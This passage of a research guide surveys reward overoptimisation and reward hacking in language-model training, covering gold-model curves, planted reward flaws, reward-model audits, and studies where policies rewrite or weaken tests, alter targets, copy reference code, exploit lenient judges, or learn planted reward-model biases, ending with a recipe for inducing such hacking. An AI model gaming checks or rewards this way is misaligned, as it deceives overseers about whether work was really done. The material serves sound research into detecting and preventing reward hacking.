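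The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the close fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, but plain log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained in batches of 600. The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, therefore covered two prompts and gave the proxy a single update. Larger datasets also meant more varied prompts and longer training, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers according to the formula for the best policy, but no RL. Still, the fit was good from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold near 2,000 may be specific to OpenAI's older models.

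Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges that read two short stories and name the better one. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its verdicts. Each policy wrote pairs of stories, a small judge picked the better story in each pair, and DPO trained the policy on those choices. Results are Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses as in chess. In one run, the small judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions of change can be compared.

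Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a verdict. They agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that only gave a verdict did, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

With the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues found no such difference, but they compared policies at equal KL, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of steps. Each curve also comes from a single run.

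### How far to trust a gold model

Plotting these curves requires evaluating thousands of answers at dozens of checkpoints, which is practical with a gold model but would be too expensive with human raters.

The drawback is that the gold model's mistakes count as the truth. On the riddle, it scored the answer about a pothole slightly above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since a real policy can also exploit the difference between what the gold model scores highly and what people want. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one policy's stories had the same opening line at the point where the gold judge rated the policy highest. A reader who saw several of these stories would probably have liked them less than the judge did, because the judge only compared two at a time.

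Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model don't show up in the gold model's scores. The same problem arises when two reward models are trained on halves of the same data. The proxy and the gold model probably share many errors, because the proxy is trained on the gold model's choices and the two often belong to the same model family. Overoptimisation, measured by real human preferences, therefore probably starts earlier than the gold model's scores suggest.

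Shared preferences could also distort comparisons between proxies. The gold judge for the stories gave verdicts without reasoning, as did the small judges that performed better. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies trained by each kind of small judge, it chose those trained by verdict-only judges about half the time (42 of 80 cases).

The choice of gold model can determine whether the gold score falls at all. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Best-of-n against the other models showed almost no decline when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but the gold score fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was one trained with 15% of labels flipped. Trying a second gold model is an easy way to check any conclusion from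 this kind of experiment.

For studying reward hacking, the biggest drawback is that nobody knows what the small model gets wrong. It might overrate length, a confident tone, or some combination of features that has no name. Without knowing the cue, experimenters can't log how often it appears or run a control that removes only that flaw from the reward. The closest control is to train on the gold model's scores, which removes all of the proxy's errors at once. This can show that the errors caused the fall, but not which ones the policy exploited.

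## Planting a known flaw in the reward

An experimenter who plants a flaw in the reward knows from the start what triggers it. They can write the flawed reward as a few lines of code, or bias a set of preference pairs and let a reward model learn the flaw from them. Code is easier to control, but a biased reward model is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the reward's errors come from data.

### Writing the reward by hand

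The course by walkinglabs includes a function that is supposed to favour detailed, well-organised and polite answers. It adds up four things:

- the number of characters divided by 100
- 0.5 if the answer contains a list marker, which is either a hyphen followed by a space or "1."
- 0.5 if it contains the double asterisks that mark bold text
- 0.3 for each of four stock phrases, such as "Hope this helps"

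The course gives two sample answers to a request to explain PPO's KL penalty in one sentence. The first correctly explains that the penalty stops the new policy from moving too far from the reference policy. It scores 1.23 because it is 123 characters long and has no list, bold text or stock phrase. The second offers to help, then lists three points in bold: PPO is very important, KL is also very important, and "hope this helps". It explains nothing but scores 3.55, nearly three times as much, with 1.65 for its 165 characters, 1.0 for formatting and 0.9 for three stock phrases. The totals printed in the course, 0.32 and 2.35, don't match its own code.

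This function works well for a demonstration but has two problems as an experiment. First, none of its terms depends on whether the answer is right, so quality has no reason to rise before it falls. Adding a point for a correct answer would fix that. Second, the function rewards several cues at once, and length is the only one without an upper limit. Formatting and stock phrases can add at most 2.2 points together, while an answer that fills the course's suggested limit of 256 tokens, roughly 1,000 characters, gets about 10 points for length. A policy would probably learn mainly to write as much as possible, and the run would provide little evidence about the other cues. Rewarding a single cue would make it much clearer what the policy has exploited.

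The reward code also has a flaw that nobody planned. The list check matches "1." anywhere in the text, so "The answer is 21." earns the list bonus and "The answer is 22." doesn't. On arithmetic problems, that would reward answers that end in 1. A reward function is worth testing before any large run, as walkinglabs recommends. Scoring a few hundred answers from the untrained model and reading the highest-scoring ones would probably expose a mistake like this.

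Under standard GRPO, the size of the bonus matters only relative to the other reward terms. A bonus of 0.5 beside 1 point for correctness has the same effect as a bonus of 5 beside 10 points for correctness.

### Teaching a reward model the flaw

Biased preference pairs can give a cue a predictable weight. Suppose a reward model's score is simply one weight for the cue plus another for correctness. Some training pairs differ only in the cue, and the experimenter labels the version with the cue as preferred in 90% of them. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches this rate, so

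σ(weight) = 0.9, which gives weight = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 = 2.20

In other pairs, only correctness differs, and the right answer wins 80% of the time. The weight on correctness is therefore log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. These two weights determine the result of every other comparison.

| First answer | Second answer | Score gap | Predicted share of people who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|
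| With the cue | Without it, equally correct | log 9 = 2.20 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong, same cue | log 4 = 1.39 | 80% |
| Wrong, with the cue | Right, without it | log 9 − log 4 = 0.81 | 69% |
| Right, with the cue | Wrong, without it | log 9 + log 4 = 3.58 | 97% |

The 69% in the third row is a prediction about people's choices, but the policy trains on the score, which is 0.81 higher for the wrong answer with the cue. The reward therefore always favours a cue that the labels favour only some of the time. Even if only 51% of labels favoured the cue, the version with it would still score higher, by 0.04. That gap could be enough to teach the policy to use the cue under standard GRPO, which magnifies small score differences between otherwise equal answers.

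Another way to plant a flaw is to keep every label correct but make the cue more common in good answers than in bad ones. Ordinary data probably acquires many of its flaws this way. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the cue gains weight, using DPO with a policy simple enough to solve analytically. The cue may be more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so it predicts the label directly. It may also correlate with real quality, so training gives the cue some of the weight that belongs to quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it contains the same pattern.

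The weight a reward model gives the cue depends on how well it can judge quality without it. Suppose people always choose the right answer, and when only one answer in a pair has the cue, that answer is right 90% of the time. A reward model that can't tell right from wrong can use only the cue, and gives it a weight of log 9. One that can check correctness perfectly doesn't need the cue. Moya and colleagues conclude that the cue generally gets some weight, but the two effects they describe cancel out if the model can represent everything that drives people's choices and those choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Honest labels are therefore a less reliable way to plant a flaw than pairs that differ only in the cue, and work best when the reward model is weak or the task is hard to judge.

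*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that planted a phrase in the training answers but kept the preference labels correct. The reward model was a small network that read answers through BERT, an older language model. In each prompt, a user asked a question and tentatively suggested an answer. When the suggestion was right, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they added the phrase to the rejected answer 20% of the time. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the phrase is in the better answer in 80% of the pairs that contain it.

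They then tested the reward model on pairs where this link was weaker or reversed. Its lowest accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than the 49% for random scores. In a second experiment, the task was to classify shoe reviews as positive or negative. In training, the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size. When the link changed, accuracy fell as low as 31%, which is far enough below chance to suggest that the reward model was using the topic rather than the sentiment.

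A learned flaw needs a different control from a hand-written one, because there is no bonus to set to zero. The experimenter can train a second reward model on the same pairs, but add the cue to a randomly chosen answer in each pair. The cue is then as common as before but doesn't predict the label.

### Auditing the reward model before any RL

A reward model may fail to learn the planted flaw, or may learn a broader one, such as rewarding any polite phrase. Checking for this before the RL run can avoid wasting a lot of compute. The check compares the reward model's scores on matched pairs of answers that differ only in the cue, and it needs no training and only a few thousand scores.

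If the planted flaw is a preference for a phrase, the experimenter can take several hundred new questions, write one right and one wrong answer to each, and score every answer with and without the phrase. The four scores per question show how much the phrase adds to right and wrong answers, how much correctness adds, and how often a wrong answer with the phrase beats a right one without it. If wrong answers almost never win this way, the flaw is probably too weak to lower accuracy, however reliably the phrase raises the score. Repeating the test with a neutral phrase of the same length helps show whether the reward model is only responding to the extra words.

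The audit should report both the size of the score gap and how often the version with the cue scores higher. In the invented example, that version scores higher in every matched pair, although only 90% of the labels favoured the version with the cue. The average gap, 2.20, recovers the weight on the cue. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points.

An average gap can also mislead, because if the cue raises some scores and lowers others, the average may be near zero even when the reward model relies heavily on the cue. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, avoid this by averaging the squared gaps. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on two planted flaws that could serve as templates. In one, the safer of two answers usually contained more copies of an emoji. In the other, the model chose between two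 hotels, and the better hotel also tended to be better on seven details that had no bearing on its value, such as the age of the building. The test data reversed both links. Because they generated the emojis and hotel details themselves, they could change these without changing anything else.

Jargon or vagueness can't simply be pasted in. A language model has to rewrite the answer, and it may change other things along the way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to take the feature out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original, so any general effect of rewriting should be present on both sides. (Their printed prompt for removing list formatting actually asks for the removal of flattery, so anyone reusing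 the prompts should correct it.)

These audits test only for cues that someone has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for unknown cues by generating possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and checking them on altered answers. It identified six likely flaws from 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Such a search is useful even when the planted flaw works, because the reward model may have another flaw that is easier to exploit.

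### Flaws that come from ordinary data

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. They tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three language-model judges. They tested for bias toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. Three people also compared each pair of answers, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

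The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five cues, a cue's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, but the reward models' rate was close to the human one. Auditing a reward model therefore doesn't show whether a judge is free of the same bias.

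Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 of the training pairs to see where the preferences came from. When only one answer had a list, the labellers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of matched pairs, so training seems to have amplified a modest preference in the data.

Lists are a weak example of a harmful flaw, though, because people in the audit also preferred them, at about the same rate as the reward models. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% could happen without training exaggerating the preference. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% rate exactly would score lists higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, in every pair, so lists would win 100% of the time. Comparing the actual score gaps with 0.64 would better test whether training exaggerated it.

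Length is more worrying because reward models and people disagreed about it. The training data doesn't readily explain that disagreement, because the correlation between length and people's choices was about the same there as in the audit. Experiments like Ng's, where the experimenters planted the pattern themselves, give stronger evidence that a pattern in the pairs can cause a flaw.

### A keyword that spread while the answers improved

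Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, followed a planted cue, the word "AI", from the preference pairs through the reward model to the trained policy. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and kept mentioning AI, while the rest were bad and didn't. The difference in quality was extreme, since the bad training examples, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote on request, told users to do harmful things without any warning.

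This model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. The labels followed the quality of the answers. If anything, GPT-4.1 seemed biased against the keyword, since it chose the version without it in 79.4% of matched pairs.

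The reward model still learned to favour the keyword. Hahm and colleagues audited it on 1,000 matched pairs for new prompts, and it gave the version with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of them. The average scores were 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without, a gap of 0.61. If the reward model had relied on the keyword alone, an imbalance of 41.21 to 0.12 would have produced a much larger gap of log 343, or about 5.8. Differences in its scores evidently came mostly from the rest of the answer.

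Both PPO and DPO raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better. GPT-4.1 preferred them to the original policy's answers increasingly often as the keyword spread, and sample answers from the PPO run changed from harmful to helpful. GPT-4.1 was not an independent judge, because it had also labelled the training pairs, but it favoured answers without the keyword, so the keyword itself is unlikely to have inflated these results.

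The keyword "AI" also spread because the policy's good answers already contained it, so any reward for quality would make it more common. Hahm and colleagues tested this with four independent reward models, which gave the version with "AI" the higher score in only 13–30% of matched pairs. Best-of-n with these reward models still made the keyword more common. A cue can therefore spread under a reward that penalises it, and someone who looked only at the cue's frequency would wrongly blame the reward.

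In the reverse test, they trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them for PPO on two other policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which the keyword had no such link with quality. By the checkpoint with the best answers, Qwen3-4B used the keyword in 21.4% of its answers, up from 10.0% before training, and Llama-3.2-3B used it in 15.0%, up from 11.0%. These increases are a better estimate of the effect of the reward flaw alone, and they are far smaller than the rise to 100%. To check whether the keyword would have spread anyway, they used best-of-n with an independent reward model, and the keyword became slightly rarer. PPO with an unbiased reward model would have been a closer comparison.

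A weak link between the keyword and quality was enough to spread the keyword. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the share of answers containing it from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the share didn't rise. Hahm and colleagues also took an ordinary preference dataset and mixed in pairs in which only the preferred answer had the keyword. When these pairs made up only 5% of the data, the keyword spread about as much as it had with the original biased pairs.

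### Planting about fifty flaws at once

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit a long list of invented reward-model flaws. Anthropic published their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which repeats an earlier experiment where teams of researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, for example that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate and health advice lower for telling people to see a doctor. The model then wrote six answers to each of many ordinary prompts. For four of the six, the researchers told it to maximise the reward model's score and gave it an opening that started it planning how to exploit the biases. In place of a reward model, a classifier counted how many of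 the biases each answer applied, and this count was the reward. The researchers then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the biases out of the DPO data. DPO increased the model's use of these five as well as the biases in the data. Training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers increased only the biases in the data and made the other five rarer than before. They think their filter may have missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those examples would have taught the model to leave the bias out, whereas DPO trains only on the difference between the two answers in each pair.

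The model's exploitation spread to the held-out biases, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of habits, although it had read about all of the biases in the documents. An experimenter who plants several cues can likewise leave some out of the reward to test how far the exploit spreads beyond the rewarded cues.

The reward contained no term for quality, and whether a bias made an answer worse depended on the question. Adding chocolate does no harm to a brownie recipe but ruins an onion soup. To make the biases easy to detect, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote test questions for which a biased answer would be clearly inappropriate. The choice of questions can also determine whether a planted flaw lowers accuracy.

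### Making the cue compete with being right

A planted flaw lowers accuracy only if the policy has to give up some correct answers to get more of the cue. A good answer could include the keyword "AI", so the policy didn't have to make this trade, and the answers improved as the keyword spread.

The invented reward model has the same limitation. A wrong answer with the cue beats a right answer without it, but a right answer with the cue gets the highest score, 3.58. Strong optimisation would therefore bring accuracy close to 100%, as it did in the version of the three-answer example where right answers could also have the cue. Increasing the cue's weight doesn't remove the need for the cue and correctness to compete, since a right answer with the cue still scores higher than a wrong one with it.

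One of the simplest ways to make reward conflict with accuracy is to reward agreement with a wrong hint. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and gives half of them a hint that suggests a wrong answer. Only the hinted answer earns a reward on those questions, while only the correct answer does on the rest. The paper uses this reward to optimise prompts, but the same reward would work equally well for RL.

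Suppose a policy starts out 70% accurate and ignores the hints. It earns a reward on 70% of the questions without hints and none of the others, for an average of 0.35. If it learns to follow every hint and otherwise answers as before, its average reward rises to 0.85 and its accuracy falls to 35%. No answer can match both the hint and the truth, so the policy can't earn the extra reward without losing accuracy.

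A bonus gives finer control than an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point on every question, and agreeing with a wrong hint earns b points. If the policy would be right with probability p, trying to answer correctly earns p points on average, so agreeing earns more whenever b is greater than p. With b = 0.8, agreeing earns more only on questions the policy would get right less than 80% of the time. With b = 2, it earns more on all of them. A smaller bonus therefore preserves the incentive to answer correctly on more questions, and accuracy on questions without hints can still improve while the exploit becomes more common.

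The cue that earns the bonus has to be the agreement itself. A phrase like the one Ng and colleagues planted, "Yes, you are right.", doesn't by itself conflict with accuracy, because the policy can write it and then give the correct answer. That response would be contradictory but earn both rewards, so it is safer to base the bonus on the final answer than on the wording around it.

A length limit can make an otherwise harmless phrase compete with the working for tokens. Suppose answers end at 200 tokens, a mathematics problem needs 120 tokens of working, and each polite sentence takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5 points. A right answer earns 1 point and leaves room for eight polite sentences, for a total of 5. An answer containing only polite sentences fits 20 of them and earns 10. This works only if the bonus applies to every repetition. If each phrase counted only once, as in the walkinglabs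 function, all four phrases would fit beside the working.

With this design, accuracy may recover if the evaluation allows longer answers. In other experiments, that would suggest that the length limit caused the fall rather than the reward. Here the limit is part of the flaw, so the control has to keep the same limit and remove only the bonus. If accuracy also falls without the bonus, the limit is too tight for the task.

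An experimenter can also use the answer key to make the phrase compete directly with correctness, for example by adding the bonus only when the answer is wrong. This is artificial, but it matches the three-answer example exactly and works with any phrase. Because the reward then depends on the answer key, accuracy has to be tested on separate questions.

A test for a hint-based flaw should include both questions with wrong hints and questions without them. A policy that follows every wrong hint may do as well as before on ordinary MMLU questions, or possibly better, because the reward for those was correct throughout. Reporting accuracy separately for each set would show the drop on questions with wrong hints, which a single average could hide, particularly if only a few questions have hints.

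## Getting the policy to find the flaw

A planted flaw has no effect on training until the policy writes an answer that exploits it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports eight settings in which Qwen3-4B could earn a bonus for including a cue, such as a particular word or a blessing. In two of them the policy never learned to exploit the bonus, and in the other six it took between 68 and 478 steps. Whether and how quickly the policy learns the exploit depends largely on how often it already produces it, and on how much more reward the exploit earns than an ordinary attempt at the same question.

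### How often a group contains the exploit

GRPO can reinforce the exploit only in groups that contain it. If each answer contains the exploit with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Base rate | Groups of 8 with an exploit | Groups of 64 with an exploit | Exploits in 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 2.6 |
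| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 26 |

Larger groups make GRPO reinforce a rare success more strongly, but they don't produce more exploits for the same amount of sampling. At a base rate of 1%, 256 answers contain 2.6 exploits on average, whether they form 32 groups of 8 or 4 groups of 64. If only one answer in a group of n earns a reward, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

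The formula assumes the same base rate on every prompt. Suppose the 1% is an average of 10% on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. Then only about 10% of groups of 64 contain an exploit, rather than 47%. This is why the base rate is worth measuring for each prompt.

### A hidden bonus for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how much a low base rate delays hacking. Prime Intellect sells RL training services, and the article also invites researchers to run similar experiments on its platform. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, on the reward

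(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The visible score measures how well the answer does the task in the prompt. The hidden score is 1 if the answer contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the word counts. The prompt contains no instruction to use the word.

In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest. Prime Intellect tried each word separately and counted the steps until half the stories contained that word.

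| Hidden word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that a policy takes longer to learn a rare exploit but can still learn it. "Tuesday" supports this, since it rose from almost none of the stories to nearly half. But the three lowest base rates are very uncertain. They match 1, 2 and 3 stories out of 640, and one story in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The counts are too small to show which of the three words was rarest.

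How naturally a word fits the task may also matter. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper key", but "Tuesday" required a different kind of story. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "river" rose by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer.

Prime Intellect then varied the difficulty of the visible task, using "silver" as the hidden word. The policy had to write short texts that met requirements such as exactly five sentences and no commas.

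| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every check had to pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all the checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

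If a task is impossible or trivially easy, every answer in a group gets the same visible score, and only the hidden word separates them. If the policy can still improve at the task, the visible score also separates the answers and competes with the word. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps may be chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing.

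Prime Intellect also told the policy not to use any word containing the letter "v". This rule forbids "silver", but it also forbids many ordinary words, so the visible score became harder to raise and "silver" spread more readily than before.

The effects of prompt wording were less consistent. Telling the models not to write about metals brought take-off forward from step 64 to step 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Telling them they could optimise for any scoring pattern also sped up hacking in the smaller model, but the larger model didn't hack within 100 steps when given this prompt. These results come from single runs, so they are weak evidence for choosing one prompt over another.

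The variance of the hidden score within groups peaked within two steps of take-off, which Prime Intellect defines as the word's frequency passing 50%. This is almost mathematically necessary, because a score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. The peak therefore confirms take-off but gives little advance warning of it, and counting the word is just as informative.

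Prime Intellect says that showing these effects takes 30 minutes and costs $0.64, which makes this a good first experiment. However, it mainly tests whether the policy finds the flaw, because using "silver" doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. In a run that used the average of all the checks, the visible score rose to 0.95 while "silver" also came to dominate the answers.

### Coding exploits that Qwen 3 barely learned

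*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a much less successful attempt. The group built djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest required only a particular string in a comment. A harder one involved altering the inputs from which the checker computed the expected output. Each kind of exploit had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed whether the program worked. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a policy could in principle work out the exploit.

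EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The gap also overstated the hacking, because some programs were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

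EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Qwen could find the exploits about as well as GPT-OSS but rarely used them unprompted, which EleutherAI suspects is related to the slow progress under RL.

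In a follow-up, EleutherAI measured how often GPT-OSS 20B produced the exploits at the start of fine-tuning, and found two in about 10,000 attempts. At that rate, only about one in twenty RL steps with 256 answers each would contain an exploit. EleutherAI used fine-tuning instead of RL in this study, partly because its learning curve was more predictable.

Most of the first exploits looked accidental. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. Searching the policy's reasoning for such words would therefore miss many early exploits, so checking the answers is safer.

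### What a few cheating examples changed

*Countdown-Code* gives the policy a much simpler exploit. The policy must combine a few given numbers using ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the solution. The true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original puzzle, and it is not used in training. A policy can earn the proxy reward without the true reward by changing the target or by rewriting the test so it accepts anything.

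Eight models went through GRPO on this task. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting RL. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't hacked under RL alone, now reached peak hacking rates of 80–90% during training. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

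When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This shows that the cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the hacking. The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. After fine-tuning on them, the 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by RL alone, changed the target.

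A larger share of cheating examples generally led to earlier and more frequent hacking. With sets of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with a 5% share, although its instruction-tuned version had reached 60% through RL alone. Qwen2.5-3B may have learned to solve the puzzles from the other 95% of the examples, and so had less to gain from cheating.

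### Why the results differ

The choice of Qwen 3 can't fully explain EleutherAI's failure. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let policies rewrite the function that tested their programs. After RL, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B hacked 79% and 75% of the time. Their exploit was probably easier to learn, because the same rewritten test works on every problem. EleutherAI's policies had to work out different exploits from different hints, so success on one problem was less useful on the next.

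Wu and Tang also show how much a policy's hacking depends on the other ways it can earn reward. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but usually wrote new tests that their own programs failed. After about 10 steps they mostly turned to solving the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that couldn't fail. This happened with all five random seeds.

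Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. Since the problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of reward for correct work encourages hacking.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write fast code for graphics processors. The model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. They think these answers were probably the only ones in their groups to get any reward, so GRPO strongly reinforced them. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but still needed stricter checks.

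Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the base rate and the chance of a reward together. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with language-model judges that sometimes accepted meaningless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns they calculated

exposure = answers per step × base rate × share of cases in which the judge accepts the pattern

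This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. The patterns were naturally rare, with only 19 matches in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues raised their base rates by including them in a short round of fine-tuning.

The policy went on to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 was it the pattern that the judge accepted most often. No exploit became common in the 12 runs on easy problems, or in three runs on hard problems without the added patterns.

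GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain the effect of difficulty. In a group of 8 where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, so each accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two-thirds of answers to easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. GRPO therefore reinforced the same exploit much more strongly on hard problems. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

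In these runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns in three further runs. The second pattern had an exposure of 0.89 to 1.46, but it took off after the first and had replaced it by step 300. An exposure of 1.92 isn't a general minimum for the first exploit either, because "Tuesday" took off in Prime Intellect's run even though it would have appeared in only about 0.2 stories per batch at first. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high, which may be why far fewer examples were enough, although learning rates can't be compared exactly between methods that update all of a model's weights and methods that train a small add-on. Still, two experiments with the same base rate can clearly give opposite results.

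How strongly a cue is associated with good answers also affects when it takes off. For each cue, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the odds of finding it in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A cue about equally common in both took off at step 68, while one with roughly half the odds in successful answers took off at step 478. This is a loose pattern from only six runs, but it makes sense, because training that rewards good answers also makes the features that appear in them more common.

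A cue lowers accuracy only if it competes with correctness, but that competition also slows its spread. The practical solution is to choose a cue that conflicts with correctness and make sure its base rate is high enough for it to spread anyway.

### A complete recipe on GSM8K

The experiment below uses such a cue, agreement with a wrong hint. Many of the settings come from published runs, but the combination is only a suggestion and may need adjusting.

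1. **Choose the policy and true measure.** Use Qwen3-4B-Base, which has plenty of room to improve on GSM8K. Like Rentschler and Roberts, ask for the final answer in a box, take the last box in each solution, and compare it with the answer key after removing commas, currency symbols and units from the key. Also check about 50 rejected answers by hand.

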